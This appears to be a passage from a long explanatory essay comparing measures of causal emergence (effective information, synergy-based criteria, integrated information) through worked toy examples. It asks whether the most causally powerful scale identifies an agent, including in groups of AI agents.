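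### Causal power or efficiency

The example of the competing teams shows what changed in the revised theory. By choosing who works now, an analyst can determine only which team works next. This is one bit of influence whether the analyst describes the system by agents or by teams. The macroscale scores three times as high because it has only two states with which to capture that bit, while the microscale has eight.

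This looks more like efficiency than power. Suppose the dimmer with 256 settings is slightly unreliable and transmits 7 of its 8 bits, for a score of 0.875. If someone uses only its two ends and these work perfectly, the score rises to 1, although they now control only 1 bit. Similarly, merging the six agents in the ring raises the score but lowers EI from 2.19 bits to 1. Someone who wants to influence which agent works next has good reason to prefer the microscale.

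The same applies to Hoel's top-heavy system with two groups of four. Its score rises from 0.14 at the microscale to 0.41 at the macroscale, but both scores correspond to about 0.41 bits of EI. EI couldn't have risen, because the groups are equal in size. The gain in score comes entirely from dividing EI by a smaller number at the macroscale.

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) describes a limitation of a similar ratio, the fraction of predictive information that comes from direct effects and not from higher-order combinations. Coarse-graining changes both the numerator and the denominator, so a higher value doesn't show how much information has survived. The revised theory's score has the same limitation.

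Hoel dropped the size term, the factor of log₂ n that turns effectiveness into EI, because it depends on the number of states and so, he argues, prevents the analyst from tracking how causation changes from scale to scale. Including the term penalizes a macroscale for having fewer states, even if the lost distinctions made no difference to what happened next. That penalty made sense when the chosen scale replaced all the others, but it makes less sense if the analyst keeps the microscale and only wants to know whether a coarser description makes cause and effect clearer.

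The gain also doesn't come only from dividing by log₂ n. Sufficiency and necessity don't involve that division, and their combined score for the competing teams rises more steeply, from 1/7 to 1. Part of this rise occurs because the microscale effects are narrower, as in the eight-state chain, but a difference remains when the effect is the same. Giving the turn to a member of the first team guarantees that this team has the job at the next step, but giving it to one of the other seven agents at random would produce the same result with probability 3/7. The individual agent therefore scores 4/7. Giving the job to the team scores 1, because the only alternative is the other team.

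The score does capture something about causes, because it is high when every distinction in a description makes a reliable and specific difference to what happens next. A high score is a good reason to use the description, but it doesn't show that the macroscale adds causal power to a system whose microscale already provides the same bit.

A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective asked Hoel almost this question, whether a gain means a better description or something that the microscale cannot explain. Hoel answered that the macroscale adds the error correction itself. He compared this to an "exclusive or" gate, whose output nobody can work out from one input alone, even though nothing about how the gate works is mysterious. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because the gate's two inputs can vary independently and so each supplies something that the other lacks. A macroscale can't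 vary independently of its microscale, so anyone who knows which agent has the turn also knows which team has the job.

The revised theory is nevertheless an improvement on the old answer to Kim, because the microscale keeps a contribution of its own, though perhaps a very small one. Hoel had come to find it odd that a macroscale could exclude the microscale even when it merged microscale states that behaved differently. But Kim could still ask what the macroscale contributes to any particular event once the microscale state is given, because a higher average score for a whole description doesn't answer that question.

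Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the revised theory yet. The closest paper, *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (November 2026), discusses the first theory. It defines emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining, and leaves each scientific community to decide which properties matter. Under that definition, the two results for the ring of agents don't contradict each other. Merging all six agents produces emergence of effectiveness and a loss of EI, and neither measure alone determines which property counts as causal power.

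### What is left of the single best scale

Modelers usually want one scale to work with. Hoel says the revised theory still gives them one, the scale at which the path ends. For the team with four kinds of pause, this is the five-state description, which also has the highest EI. An analyst can also recover the first theory by putting the size term back and weighing gains in the score against lost states.

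These methods don't always agree. For the ring, the score is highest at the scale of "working" and "paused", but EI is highest at the microscale. The competing teams have the same EI at both scales, so the first theory gives no reason to prefer the macroscale, while the revised theory gives a strong one.

Other researchers still look for a single peak in causal power. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) argues that, in systems whose parts interact locally, causal power is greatest at some middle scale. It sets each macroscale state equally often, as the first theory did, but divides EI by the number of spatial blocks to compare scales. This is a third way of adjusting for size, and it may not select the same scale as the other two. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* adds that even after an analyst has fixed the measure and the permitted groupings, several groupings may tie for the highest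 value, and the best grouping may be no better than the microscale.

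## The view that emergence shows in observed dynamics

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses "causal emergence" for a different quantity. Hoel compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, whereas Rosas and colleagues compare a whole with its parts. They imagine a scientist who has recordings of every relevant part of a system but doesn't know how it works and may be unable to intervene. They call a feature of the whole emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts.

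### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The definition relies on Paul Williams and Randall Beer's 2010 method for dividing up the information that several sources give about a target. With two sources, information is redundant if either source gives it alone, unique if only one of them does, and synergistic if it takes both together. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with eyesight. You can still see colours with either eye closed, so that information is redundant, but the sense of depth that comes from combining two views is synergistic. An extreme case of synergy is an "exclusive or" gate whose inputs are two fair coin tosses. Either input alone gives 0 bits about the output, and both together give 1 bit.

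Let R be the redundant information, U₁ and U₂ the unique information and S the synergy. Then:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

An analyst can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns, so solving for them requires an extra rule, usually a definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and Varley and Hoel note that none has become the standard.

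The choice of rule for measuring redundancy can greatly change the result. Suppose two coins lie on a table and nobody touches them. Each coin's present side gives 1 bit about how the pair will lie later, and together they give 2 bits. At least two ways of dividing these 2 bits satisfy the equations. In one, each coin carries 1 unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy. Another comes from a common rule, minimum mutual information, which counts as redundant the smallest amount that any source provides. Here that is 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

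No rule is likely to settle the matter. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three properties, each extending a basic feature of ordinary information theory, cannot all hold at once. One of them is that no piece of information is negative. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that, with three or more sources, two systems can have identical pieces under any decomposition of the usual kind but different total information.

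### The practical criterion

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about its future. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI, with synergy about outcomes that matter for the system's task. Calculating the synergy directly requires a rule for redundancy and, in a large system, a great deal of data. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut for a feature V that the analyst has chosen:

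Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(part j now; V later)

If Ψ is positive, V is emergent under any redundancy rule with a few basic properties. The calculation takes the parts one at a time, so the work grows only linearly with their number. A stricter version compares V with groups of up to k parts.

They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In downward causation, V predicts the future of a particular part in a way that no single part does. In their example, the next value of the first bit in a row depends on the row's parity, which is whether its number of ones is even or odd. In causal decoupling, V predicts its own future or that of another collective feature, and the connection doesn't show in any single part. This happens if the row's parity tends to persist while every individual bit changes at random. If Ψ is positive and V gives no information about any single part's next state, V is causally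 decoupled.

### One system under three measures

Parity needs only two bits. Suppose two agents vote yes or no at every step. Each vote is random, but whether the agents agree never changes:

| Now | Next: both yes | Next: both no | Next: only first yes | Next: only second yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes, or both no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one yes | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every state leads to two equally likely states, so the microscale has an EI of log₂ 4 − 1 = 1 bit. Merging the states into "agree" and "disagree" gives two states that each always lead to themselves, so the EI is still 1 bit. Merging therefore brings no gain under the first theory, but it raises the revised theory's score, EI divided by log₂ n, from 1/2 to 1.

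For the practical criterion, let V be whether the agents agree, and let all four starting states be equally common. Whether they agree now gives 1 bit of information about whether they agree later. Neither vote alone gives any information about later agreement, because each agent is equally likely to agree or disagree with the other whichever way it votes. So Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. V also gives no information about how either agent will vote next, so V is causally decoupled.

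Now take two agents who never communicate, each of whom repeats its own last vote forever, like the coins on the table. Whether they agree never changes here either, and neither vote predicts it alone:

| System | EI, microscale | EI, macroscale | Revised score, microscale | Revised score, macroscale | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes are random, agreement persists | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each agent repeats its own vote | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

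The second system has no emergence under either of Hoel's theories, but the practical criterion gives it one bit. The criterion tests whether any single part predicts V, not whether the parts affect one another, so a positive Ψ is not enough to show that a group of agents is coordinating. An older measure from Balduzzi and Tononi does separate the two systems, though *Flickering Emergences* (Varley, 2022) describes it as a rough heuristic. The measure takes the information that the whole gives about its own future and subtracts what each part gives about its own, which yields 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit for the first system and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the second.

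The result also depends on what counts as a part. We could describe the first system by the first agent's vote and whether the second agent agrees with it. Agreement is then itself a part and predicts itself perfectly, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. EI and the revised score stay the same because they depend only on the states and transitions. Mediano and colleagues accept that Ψ depends on the choice of parts, because they think the results of a theory about wholes and parts should change when the parts do.

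Treating each member as a part is reasonable for a team, but other systems have no obvious division into parts. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) relates causal emergence to the final reward of agents trained by reinforcement learning. To measure emergence, it splits a graph in two, averages within each half and compares the halves with the whole. The result could change if the graph were split differently.

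### Results from recordings

The practical criterion's main strength is that researchers can apply it to systems they can only observe. Rosas and colleagues first tried it on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called particles, hold together and can move across the grid. Rosas and colleagues sent two particles towards each other on a 15-by-15 grid, defined V as the types of particle present, and ran the game for 1,000 steps. Ψ was 0.58 bits. V gave 0.99 bits about its own final value but at most 0.009 bits about any one cell, so they suggest that V may be causally decoupled.

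They also analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque as it reached for things. V was the monkey's wrist position, estimated from the electrodes' signals. Ψ was about 1.3 bits over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive for intervals of up to about a fifth of a second. Christoph Riedl has since applied the criterion to groups of language-model agents.

In each case, someone had to choose the feature V, and a low score for one feature doesn't rule out emergence in another. Calculating the synergy directly avoids this choice but quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows.

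A negative score doesn't rule out emergence, even for the chosen feature, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. Suppose each of ten agents holds a copy of the same one-bit instruction, which never changes, and casts a random vote, with the parity of the ten votes persisting over time. If V records both the instruction and the parity, it gives 2 bits of information about its own future. Each agent gives 1 bit about that future, because it holds the instruction. Ψ is therefore 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is still emergent.

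*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, January 2026) offers a remedy. The first correction takes the information that all n parts share and adds it back n − 1 times. For the ten agents this gives −8 + 9 = 1 bit, which is the right answer. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups.

They tested the method on ten simulated birds, with 20 runs at each setting, and on six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish. V was the centre of the group:

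| Group | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds that don't avoid one another | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds with moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds with strong avoidance | 0.34 | barely changed |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction makes the criterion more sensitive and can change the conclusion. Rosas and colleagues had found emergence only in flocks with moderate avoidance, but with all the corrections, the tightest flock scores highest. Sas and colleagues also treat a negative score for downward causation in the fish as evidence that there is none, although negative scores are inconclusive.

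This means the analyst must choose a redundancy rule after all. Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which can count different information as shared when the parts provide equal amounts, as with the two coins. This matters for groups of similar animals. For example, ten fish might ignore one another but swim so smoothly that each fish's measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with its next one. For normally distributed measurements with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ log₂ (1 − r²). The average of the ten also has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, which gives 1.20 bits. Each fish has a correlation of 0.9/√10 with the next average, which gives 0.061 bits, or 0.61 bits summed over the ten fish. So Ψ = 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59 bits, and the first correction raises it to 1.14.

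Fish that ignore one another could therefore score as high as the real schools did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* notes that analysts often correct the criterion by comparing it with shuffled data, and that the kind of shuffling matters. Shifting each part's recording by a different amount of time preserves how that part behaves over time but destroys any coordination between parts. If the coordinating voters switch between agreement and disagreement at one step in a hundred, their score is 0.92 bits and falls to 0 after such a shift. Two independent voters who each change their vote at one step in a hundred score 0.86 bits before and after. For the fish, the equivalent would be to assemble artificial schools from animals recorded at different times.

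### Does mutual information measure causes?

Rosas and colleagues criticise Hoel's practice of setting every state equally often, because it can include transitions that the system never makes. Their own method doesn't require choosing an intervention distribution, but its result still depends on the distribution of states in the data. If the two voters start in agreement and agreement never changes, V is constant throughout the recording and Ψ is 0. Over many recordings, of which a proportion p start in agreement, Ψ equals h(p), the same curve as for the eight-state chain.

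Hoel makes this objection in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, with an argument similar to his one about the light switch. In a ring of gates where each gate copies the one before it, every gate always determines the next, but the mutual information between present and future depends entirely on how varied the starting states are.

Mediano and colleagues reply that their formulas need only a joint distribution of present and future states, which can come from interventions or from observation. If it comes from interventions and the system meets some further conditions, the results are causal in Pearl's sense. If it comes from observation, the results are generally about prediction, as in the work of the economist Clive Granger, who counted one process as a cause of another if the first helps predict the second. The causal and predictive readings coincide when the analyst has measured every relevant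 variable.

The reply addresses hidden causes but not how varied the observed states are. The voting example has no hidden causes, yet Ψ still ranges from 0 to 1 bit depending on the starting states. An analyst who obtains the distribution by intervening must also choose how often to set each state, and so loses the advantage of not having to choose. In this example, the sign of Ψ is more dependable than its size, because Ψ is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The dependence on observed data is appropriate for someone who only wants to predict a group's normal behaviour.

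Varley and Hoel raise a different objection, that the approach describes joint effects at a single scale and never compares a macroscale with a microscale. Mediano and colleagues answer that V is a macroscopic variable. In the voting example, V is the same variable as Hoel's macroscale, but Rosas and colleagues compare it with each vote separately, while Hoel compares it with the complete microscale. Anyone who knows both votes knows whether the agents agree, so the approach doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality. For the same reason, it doesn't answer Kim's argument, which concerns the complete physical state rather than each part separately.

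Information decomposition can also compare scales. Varley and Hoel generated 200 random systems of three on-off elements and made a finer version of each by splitting one element into two that behaved identically. The total information about the future stayed the same, but in all 200 cases the coarser version had a higher share of synergy. Duplicating an element adds redundancy, which partly explains this result. Among 185 nearly deterministic systems, however, many of the coarser versions had less synergy than the finer ones.

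*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* applies the same idea to EI and describes causal emergence as macroscale variables absorbing synergy. In the voting example, the microscale's 1 bit of EI is entirely synergy between the votes. Merging the votes turns this synergy into information that a single variable carries about its own future.

### Emergence that comes and goes

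All these measures are averages, and Varley examined individual steps. The information that a present state x gives about a particular next state y is log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]. This is negative when y was less likely given x than in general, so knowing the present would have misled an observer. For the voters who switch between agreement and disagreement at one step in a hundred, each step without a switch contributes log₂ (0.99/0.5) = 0.99 bits to Ψ and each switch contributes log₂ (0.01/0.5) = −5.64 bits, but the average is still 0.92 bits.

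Varley calls this flickering emergence and found it using both Hoel's approach and that of Rosas and colleagues. In a network of four on-off elements, grouping the elements into pairs raised effectiveness, but about 53% of the transitions that were informative at the microscale became misleading at the macroscale. In the resulting two-element system, the whole's synergistic information about its own future averaged 0.031 bits but was negative for 5 of the 16 possible transitions. In a map of connections in a human brain, grouping turned about 22% of the informative links into misleading ones.

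These percentages count kinds of transition, not how often each occurs, and Varley notes that the misleading ones in the four-element network were generally rare. The average synergy in the two-element system was also tiny, so frequent reversals are unsurprising. Not every emergent feature varies from step to step, and if the voters' agreement never changes, no step that actually occurs is misleading.

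Varley does not think flickering disqualifies either approach. If emergence is only a matter of useful models, a model can sometimes fail, as the model of the heart as a pump does during fibrillation. But if emergence is a real process, flickering needs more explanation. Some researchers have linked synergy in the brain to the sense of being a single self, and Varley points out that this sense should then flicker too. It is also impossible to tell from a negative value alone what caused it. When the two voters switch from agreement to disagreement, it may be the usual one-in-a-hundred event or the moment they stop coordinating, and only later votes can show which.

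## Whether the scale with the most causal power is the scale of an agent

To say that a team of AI agents broke into a network as a single agent, an investigator has to settle three things. The first is the grain of the description, such as whether to record each member's turn or only whether the team is working. The second is the boundary of the team, including whether the supervisor, the tools and the shared log belong to it. The third is whether what is inside that boundary has goals, and in particular whether it was trying to break in.

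Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A light switch has an obvious grain and an obvious boundary, but no goals. A colony of leafcutter ants clearly works to feed itself, but whether the fungus it farms is part of the colony is debatable. EI helps only with the grain. Anyone writing down the small team's transition matrix first had to decide that the pause was part of the system and the supervisor was not.

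### Romeo's desires as causes

There is still a serious case that causal power matters to agency. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) describe a common view that a living thing's parts work together in a way that gives the whole a special causal power over itself. On this view, that self-control lets an organism take the initiative and act independently of its surroundings. If the view is right, a measure of causal power should help find agents.

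Hoel went further in *Agent Above, Atom Below*, a 2017 prize essay for the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), and argued that agents causally emerge from the physics beneath them. A discussion on the institute's forum quotes the essay's conclusion that describing an agent atom by atom "will always be a failure of causal model fitting".

The essay uses an example from William James. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and if something blocks them, they press against it. Romeo moves towards Juliet too, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds a way round. His route depends on where he starts and what is in the way, but he ends up in the same place.

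A small calculation shows why this might make a desire a good cause. Suppose Romeo can be in any of four places, including his home and Juliet's house, and wants either to see Juliet or to go home. That gives eight states. An hour is long enough for him to get where he wants to go, and he doesn't change his mind:

| Romeo now | Romeo an hour later |
|---|---|
| Wants Juliet, in any of the four places | Wants Juliet, at Juliet's house |
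| Wants to go home, in any of the four places | Wants to go home, at home |

If an analyst sets each of the eight states equally often, each of the two outcomes occurs in half the trials, so EI is 1 bit out of a possible 3 and effectiveness is 1/3. Romeo's desire determines where he ends up, regardless of where he starts. Merging the four starting places so that only the desire varies therefore keeps EI at 1 bit and raises effectiveness to 1.

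In this example effective information doesn't rise, so there is no gain under the first theory, which Hoel held at the time. There could be a gain with noise or an uneven list of states. Hoel gave Quanta Magazine an everyday example. Someone who knew the state of all your atoms at midday might be unable to work out their state twelve hours later, but anyone who knows your habits can say that you will be asleep. This shows how reliable a coarse description can be, but it doesn't show purpose, because people fall asleep whether or not they are trying to.

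The essay's second idea is closer to what makes agents unusual. In isolation, Romeo's brain would move from state to state along certain paths, which may be few and simple. Once the brain is back in his body and he is in Verona, what it does changes what he sees, which changes what it does next. This adds paths between brain states that run through the outside world. Hoel compares this to connecting the outputs of a network whose signals flow only from input to output back to its inputs. A causal model of the brain alone would leave these paths out, however closely someone examined the brain. He thinks this kind of gap is peculiar to agents, or to things that look equally purposeful, and he stays neutral on whether the purposes are real or only apparent.

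Hoel suggested that the size of the change could serve as a formal measure, but regretted not having the space to develop a definition. A definition would need to exclude many things, such as a growing sand dune, which also affects itself through its surroundings because it slows the wind, which then drops more sand on it. The idea also makes the boundary harder to draw, since some of the causal structure that is supposed to make Romeo an agent lies outside him.

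### Integrated information and the boundary

Tononi's integrated information theory addresses the boundary. Albantakis told Quanta Magazine that someone could know the exact state of the whole universe, and predict everything from it, without having identified any entities. She thinks identifying them requires knowing which groups of elements hold together causally.

The theory's measure, Φ, tests whether a set of elements forms a whole. The analyst divides the set into two parts, cuts the connections from one part to the other, and calculates how much this changes the constraints that the set places on its own past and future. Φ is the smallest change that any such cut makes. Every part of a whole must both affect the rest and be affected by it, because if influence runs in only one direction between two parts, cutting the unused direction changes nothing and Φ is zero.

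An analyst then compares overlapping sets of elements at every grain. Under the theory, only the set with the highest Φ counts, so a single maximum fixes both the grain and the boundary. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) extended the measure to larger scales, where Φ can be higher than at the microscale.

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, applied these ideas to a simulated agent. The agent is three units wide and moves in a space of 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall towards it one at a time, drifting left or right. Its task is to catch blocks that are three or six units wide and avoid those that are four or five. It has a sensor on each side, with a gap between them, and each detects only whether part of a block is directly overhead. Since a single reading doesn't reveal how wide a block is, the agent has to combine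 readings as it moves. It makes the right choice 97.7% of the time.

Its control network has two sensors, two motors and three inner elements, A, B and C, each connected to the others. The network came from an earlier study, in which a genetic algorithm selected networks over successive generations for how well they did the task. For the 2020 study, the researchers built a more detailed version from 72 simple logic gates. Each motor and each inner element became a circuit of 10 to 17 gates, and a signal takes four small time steps to pass through each circuit.

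To get back to the macroscale, they treated each circuit as a black box, using a method that Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi developed in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018). The state of a box is the state of its output gate at every fourth step, and the analyst ignores everything else inside. Unlike averaging over a group, this method uses one gate to represent the whole circuit. Black-boxing suits things like neurons, whose output matters more to other neurons than the average condition of their molecules does.

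They compared the inner part of the network at both scales while it was in one particular state:

| | Microscale | Macroscale |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | 43 gates | A, B and C |
| Single elements and combinations with a causal role of their own | 55 | 5 |
| Average strength of those roles | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ | 0.032 | 0.213 |

A combination has a role of its own if it constrains the past and future in a way that its members don't separately. For example, when A and C are both on, together they determine the next state of all three elements. The least damaging cut at both scales was to the same single connection inside circuit B. At the scale of the gates, this cut affected only the two gates it connected, while at the scale of the black boxes it also changed how A and C influence B. Both descriptions are deterministic, so the higher figure at the macroscale doesn't come from averaging out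 noise.

The calculation also gave the agent a boundary that excludes its sensors and motors, which most people would include. The sensors only send signals to A, B and C, and the motors only receive signals from them, so adding either to the set reduces Φ to zero. Albantakis and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, the sensors and motors belong to the environment. By the same rule, a member of a hacking team who ran the code but never reported back would be outside the collective agent, even though that member carried out the break-in.

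They then asked what caused a move to the left, which happens when one motor is on and the other is off. At the microscale, each motor's output gate has its own immediate cause, but nothing accounts for the two outputs occurring together, because they share no direct inputs. At the macroscale, the combined action has a cause of its own, the joint state of one sensor and elements A and C. The scales differ partly because one macroscale step covers four microscale steps, which is long enough for signals from a shared source to reach both motors.

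This is the best evidence so far for a link between causal power and the scale of an agent, but it shows only that the two can coincide. The researchers designed the 72 gates to reproduce a network of seven elements, so they knew in advance which macroscale to look for. They couldn't search all the alternatives, and they allow that a smaller set of gates or an intermediate scale might have a higher Φ.

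The rules for macroscale units have also changed since. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) requires each unit to be integrated, and more integrated than any smaller system within it. In one example, four elements interact only in horizontal pairs, so two elements from different pairs cannot be treated as one unit. This rule is a sensible way to avoid grouping unconnected elements into an agent, but it creates a problem for the simulated agent. Signals flow in only one direction inside circuits A, B and C, and a one-way circuit has no integration. The three units that produced the figure of 0.213 therefore appear to fail the current test.

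### A committee, a leader and three strangers

EI includes no test for wholeness, and an example with three voters shows what difference that makes. Each voter votes yes or no, so the group has eight possible states. Their next votes could follow any of three rules. Under the first, the voters are strangers and each repeats their own vote. Under the second, they form a committee and everyone adopts the majority's view. Under the third, one voter is the leader, and everyone, including the leader, copies the leader's present vote.

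For the strangers, each of the eight states leads to itself, so EI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Grouping the states by majority leaves two groups, each of which leads to itself, and EI falls to 1 bit. Strangers who ignore one another therefore have the highest EI possible for a group this size, and they have it when they are described individually.

In the committee, four of the eight states have a majority for no, and all four lead to a unanimous no. The other four lead to a unanimous yes. Setting the committee to each of the eight states equally often makes the two outcomes equally likely, so EI is 1 bit. Merging each set of four gives two states that each lead to themselves. EI is still 1 bit, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1.

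With a leader, the four states in which the leader votes no all lead to a unanimous no, and the other four lead to a unanimous yes. The arithmetic is the same:

| Rule | EI, members | EI, group | Effectiveness, members | Effectiveness, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats their own vote | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All adopt the majority's vote | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| All copy the leader | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

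The last two rows agree because the two transition matrices differ only in the names of the states. If the voters are numbered 1, 2 and 3, with voter 1 as the leader, the committee and the leader's group do the same thing in six of the eight states. They differ when voter 1 alone votes yes or alone votes no. Swapping the names of those two states turns the committee's matrix into the leader's.

EI and effectiveness don't depend on how the states are labeled. So the match between the committee and the leader with two followers extends to every way of grouping the eight states, the gains that the revised theory assigns to those groupings, and the resulting emergent complexity. No measure that uses only the transitions between states of the whole group can distinguish the two.

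An analyst who grouped both systems by majority would see a difference, because the leader's group would score only 0.19 bits. But that grouping requires knowing which voter holds which vote, and the matrix doesn't contain that information. A search for the best grouping would group one system by the leader's vote and the other by the majority's, and give both the same score.

The difference would matter to an engineer trying to fix a group that keeps voting for something harmful. Under one rule, replacing the leader might solve the problem. The other rule has no leader, and a new member would change the result only when the other two disagreed. A group with a leader might still count as one agent, as an army might, but the leader makes its decisions.

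### Looking inside the group

A defender of causal measures can reply that the comparison left out the most useful information. Voters are separate things that an analyst can set one at a time. The next table gives the mutual information between one voter's present vote and the next state of the whole group, when all eight states are equally common at the start:

| Rule | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | All three together |
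|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats their own vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All adopt the majority's vote | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| All copy voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The committee is also the only one of the three systems in which the information from the separate votes adds up to less than the total. The members' votes provide 0.57 bits when taken one at a time, and the other 0.43 bits come only from combinations of votes. The practical criterion of Rosas and colleagues would detect this. The committee scores 0.43 bits with the majority as the chosen feature, and the leader's group scores 0 with the leader's vote as the feature.

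But that works only while the votes vary. After one round, both groups stay unanimous, so each member's vote predicts the result perfectly. If half the recordings are of a unanimous yes and half of a unanimous no, the criterion gives −2 bits for both groups. To tell the groups apart, somebody has to change individual members' votes. Changing one vote in a unanimous committee has no effect because the other two outvote it, whereas changing the leader's vote changes everyone's.

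Integrated information (Φ) also distinguishes these groups. It is zero for the strangers, who have no connections, and for the leader and followers, because the followers don't influence the leader. In the committee, every member influences every other, so Φ isn't automatically zero, and its exact value depends on the committee's present state.

*Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) examines all 40,320 systems of three on-off elements in which no two states lead to the same next state. EI is 3 bits in every one, yet the systems differ widely in how their elements constrain one another, and some consist of independent parts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three circuits that have the same pattern of transitions and could all do the same job, such as opening a toll gate after eight coins, but have different internal causal structures.

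The boundary between an agent and its environment can disappear in the same way. Albantakis and Tononi built a system from a hypothetical agent with three elements, A, B and C, and an environment with one, E. The four elements cycle through all sixteen of their possible states in a fixed order. The researchers then changed that order. The transition diagram of the whole system is still a ring of sixteen states, but element B now switches on and off whatever the others do, so A, B and C no longer form a unit separate from E. Someone who had only the diagram, without knowing which elements were on in each state, could not tell where the agent was or whether there was one.

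Jansma and Hoel acknowledge the underlying limitation in a supplement to their paper, where they write that transition matrices "do not uniquely specify a given system's mechanisms or elements" and that the revised theory could be extended to models that include both. The first theory's networks of gates already did this in part. So the example of the voters is no objection to measuring causes in general, but it does mean that anyone looking for collective agents needs a model that includes the members, and someone has to decide what counts as a member before building it.

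### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Even if the model is right and the analyst has found the scale with the most causal power, it doesn't follow that there is an agent at that scale. For example, a marble sits on a track with eight notches and two dips. It rolls to the bottom of the left dip from any of the four notches on the left, and to the bottom of the right dip from any of the four on the right. Its transition matrix is the same as the committee's and Romeo's. Describing the marble by its dip instead of its notch raises effectiveness from 1/3 to 1, even though the marble doesn't want to be in either dip.

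Hoel would probably agree. He told Quanta Magazine that the peak in EI might also identify the natural scales of rocks, tsunamis and planets, and he wrote on the forum that he thinks causal emergence is "pretty much everywhere to greater and lesser degrees". On that view, most things with a causally privileged scale are not agents. In the Quanta article, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch asked whether EI measures the kind of causal power that people feel they have when they act, and the marble example suggests that it does not.

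High causal power isn't necessary for agency either. Suppose Romeo's only desire is to reach Juliet, who lives at the far end of a street of eight houses. He starts at any house, walks one house closer every minute, and stops when he arrives. After seven minutes he is at Juliet's wherever he started, so all eight states lead to the same state and EI over that period is zero, however we group the houses. Romeo differed from the iron filings because he could reach the same goal from any starting point, but here that ability is complete degeneracy, which EI penalises.

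This system's EI is highest, at 2.75 bits, in the description that follows Romeo minute by minute and house by house. Merging the houses in any way lowers it. No consistent macroscale raises the revised theory's score either, so neither theory finds causal emergence. The description with the most causal power therefore tracks each of Romeo's steps rather than his destination.

Hoel could answer that this Romeo is too simple, and that a real one might have wanted something else. Adding a second desire does make his desire the best cause again. But the analyst has added alternatives to the list of states without making Romeo more of an agent. Whether those alternatives belong on the list is the same question about interventions that Hoel and Aaronson disagreed about.

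Integrated information is no better as a test for goals. In the simulated agent, the motors lie outside the integrated core and send nothing back to it. If someone swapped the cables to the two motors, the agent would move left whenever it should move right and would presumably fail at its task. But in any given state, the core would have the same Φ and boundary as before. A high Φ is therefore not sufficient for having goals, or at least not for pursuing them successfully.

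Purposeful behaviour does not require a high Φ either. The simulated agent always starts from the same state, and each trial lasts only a few dozen steps, so an engineer could in principle replace its core with a circuit that stores every sensor reading since the start of the trial and looks up the right move. Signals in this circuit would flow one way, so Φ would be zero, but the new agent would catch and avoid the same blocks.

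Supporters of integrated information theory can say that the replacement only behaves like an agent, because they define an agent as something that exists as a unit with its own causal border, and a lookup circuit is not such a unit. This definition is coherent, and it matters if the question is whether the thing is conscious. It is less useful to an investigator trying to predict what a group of AI agents will do, because the lookup circuit and the integrated core would do the same things.

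Jansma and Hoel make a more modest claim about people. They hold that human freedom and autonomy require the scale of psychology to contribute significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body, though other scales may contribute too. They worry that brain implants could disrupt that contribution, and call for more research on how to prevent this. The claim is plausible, since a person whose beliefs and desires had no effects would hardly be free. But they assume it rather than derive it from their calculations, and a scale can make such a contribution without being the scale of an agent, as many partial mergers in the two competing teams did.

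A condition weaker than any of these measures does seem necessary. If a group has a goal, the goal must make some difference to what the group does. Testing this requires specifying the goal and comparing how the group behaves with it to how it would behave with another goal or none.

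## Measurements on groups of language-model agents

The examples so far use imaginary committees and teams whose transition matrices fit into small tables. To calculate the EI of a real group of language-model agents, someone would first have to measure its matrix, which Jansma and Hoel assume covers every possible intervention. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a calculation for language-model agents. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches simulations of such groups for causal chains leading from the members' behaviour to a chosen group outcome, which is a different task from comparing scales.

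### What the calculation would take

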